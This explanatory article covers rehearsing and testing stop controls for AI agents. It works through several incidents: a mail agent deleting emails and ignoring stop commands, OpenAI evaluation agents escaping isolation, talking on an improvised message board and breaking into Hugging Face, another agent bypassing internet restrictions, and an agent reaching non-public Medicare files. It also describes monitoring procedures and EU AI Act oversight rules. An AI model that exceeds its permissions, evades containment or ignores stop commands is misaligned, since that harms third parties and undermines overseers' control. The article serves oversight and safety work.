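Running many trials is easier than making them independent. Suppose she clicks "end" 100 times on each of 30 mailboxes. If some mailboxes have a feature that makes "end" fail, her 3,000 clicks amount to only 30 independent tests. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring show how large this effect can be. According to Axios, Anthropic used 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 sometimes, and 20 never. Someone who repeated only one of the 8 would have seen ten successes in a row and learned almost nothing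 about the other attacks.

The calculation also assumes that failures turn up by chance. A capable agent looking for a way around a control can keep trying until it finds the one case in a thousand where the control fails. For such agents, people have to search for failures deliberately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

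### A toy inbox and a real one

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to sort her email. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* recounts that she had first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. On her real inbox it began deleting messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. Verma (2026) reports in *Is It Safe to Let Agents Run Amok?* that she lost more than 200 emails.

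Yue tried to stop the agent with messages, which work only if the software or the model acts on them. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that she had to intervene physically. The effective control was at the computer, so the agent kept deleting while she ran there.

Yue suspects that the larger inbox made the harness summarise its record (compaction). In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also says that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand but may have missed something. If compaction was the cause, more trials on the toy inbox would not have helped, because a small inbox never fills the record. After 2,995 clean runs there, she could have soundly concluded that the failure rate was below 0.1% for toy inboxes, but not for her real inbox.

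A trial of an intervention applies to a real case only if the two match in everything that affects the intervention. For a mail agent, that includes the size of the mailbox, the length of the run, the permissions and the device the overseer uses to give the command. She may not know in advance which of these matter, so she should copy the real conditions as closely as she can. For example, the company could restore a backup of a full mailbox to a test server and stop the agent from a phone several hours into the run.

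The exact wording of a command may matter too. Tom's Hardware mentions readers who told Yue that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" message built into its code. If they are right, she had an intervention she didn't know about, and she could have discovered it in a minute while she was still testing on the toy inbox.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of solutions to their tasks. These are the main dates from OpenAI's technical report, except that the date on which Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's summary of that company's own report:

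| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, rebuilds it and resumes cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
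| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and discover the link to Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work with the responsible family of models has been shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another version from that family and shuts it down |

OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on June 27, but its staff did not know that they needed to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen some of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same record as a failure to act on several warnings.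 OpenAI began stopping the evaluation for good on July 19, 22 days after the advice not to stop.

The rebuilt service then gave false reassurance. On July 6 three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but three blocked attempts rule out only a failure rate above 63% for the control, even if nobody is looking for a gap in it. Less than two days later, an attempt succeeded.

Hugging Face made the first intervention that protected it, cutting off the agents' access about two days after they entered its production systems. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Like the master switch for the two servers, the intervention worked without that knowledge. But it protected only Hugging Face. The agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks and kept running until July 19.

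A shutdown needs checking afterwards. For six days, OpenAI had a report that everything was off while one little-used model, discovered on July 29, was still running. In a rehearsal, someone other than the person who gave the shutdown command should search for anything still running.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since revised its procedure, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first steps. Detectors read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to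 pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The main change is that responders who are unsure must now pause the evaluation unless they have a reason to let it continue. On June 27, they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes the decision easier under pressure but leads to more needless pauses.

An hour may pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause, even if everyone keeps to the schedule. That would have been fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that lasted two days, but the mail server would finish its three-minute job before the alert arrived. A company whose agent can do irreversible harm in minutes needs an automatic stop, or a hold like the one in the mail agent's harness.

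The monitoring is required for training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also covers every other use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

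There is little evidence about performance. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But this is a test on a past incident, and OpenAI had used hindsight from that incident to improve the monitors in its retrospective review. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it could do worse on a new kind of incident. An earlier page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on June 27 they let the run continue despite an alert.

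A real incident tested the procedure on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The manual stop worked once somebody used it, so what TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls a failed kill switch was only a failure of the automatic stop.

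Two and a half hours is five times the limit. Either the alert had the highest priority and staff broke the rule, or it had a lower priority and the rule failed to cover an agent that had reached the live internet against its restrictions. In both cases, staff expected the run to stop, and when it continued they could easily have concluded that it was allowed to. A company can rehearse this situation by planting a harmless violation, switching off the automatic stop and timing how long staff take to stop the run themselves.

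One publicly described case can't show how often these procedures fail, because the public is more likely to hear of a procedure when it fails. OpenAI responded to this case by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

### An Australian portal

The third incident began before the other OpenAI case but came to light later. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than a public model was researching medical spending when it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the access by August 12, after a review of past runs. On September 10, it emailed Services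 Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, which took the portal offline on September 15.

That is 88 days in total. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access and another 29 to report it, and the agency took the last five to read the email, confirm the flaw and act. Taking the portal offline prevented further access through it, but this came long after the original access. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

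Between August and September, OpenAI knew about the flaw but could not take the portal offline, and the agency, which could have done so at any time, didn't know that it should. The government's own systems had not detected the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

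The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. To rehearse such a channel, someone sends a harmless test report and times how long it takes to reach a person who can switch off the affected system. A rehearsal would have revealed this delay. The mail agent's supplier and its customers could do the same with a test notice that an update has broken "pause".

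OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised the company would notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. OpenAI is also reviewing tests back to November 2025 for similar cases.

### When to rehearse again

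A successful rehearsal is evidence about the system as it was that day. OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so the company should not wait for an update that obviously concerns the stop controls. What it has to repeat depends on the change:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Anything that needs its cooperation, the time before it submits a job, and "end", in case it now starts helpers |
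| The harness | Every command in every state |
| The mail server | Cancelling a job and restoring a backup |
| Permissions or credentials | Revoking them, and the list of what the agent can do |
| Staff or working hours | Alerts, authority and contact details |

Some changes are unannounced, so the company also needs to try its controls on a regular schedule. If a control can break at any time and is tried weekly, it will have been broken for three and a half days on average when a trial reveals the fault. With an hourly automatic trial, the average is half an hour. The company can choose the interval by asking how long it would accept running the agent without that control.

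### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
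- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last point is stricter than it may seem, because a "pause" button that stops the mail agent while the server keeps deleting would hardly bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

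The Act requires less evidence than this list might suggest. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that a particular overseer understands the system or can stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but prescribes no test of what they know. Article 9 requires the system itself to be tested against metrics chosen in advance before it goes on the market, and the technical documentation must include signed test reports. A provider should therefore have some evidence that the stop function works. But these provisions don't specify how many trials to run, which states to test or what failure rate is acceptable, so the only evidence might be one successful press of the stop button when little was happening.

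An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. For the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Even once the duties apply, Article 14 would probably not cover cases like the three incidents. Sorting a private inbox is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which is what OpenAI's agents were doing.
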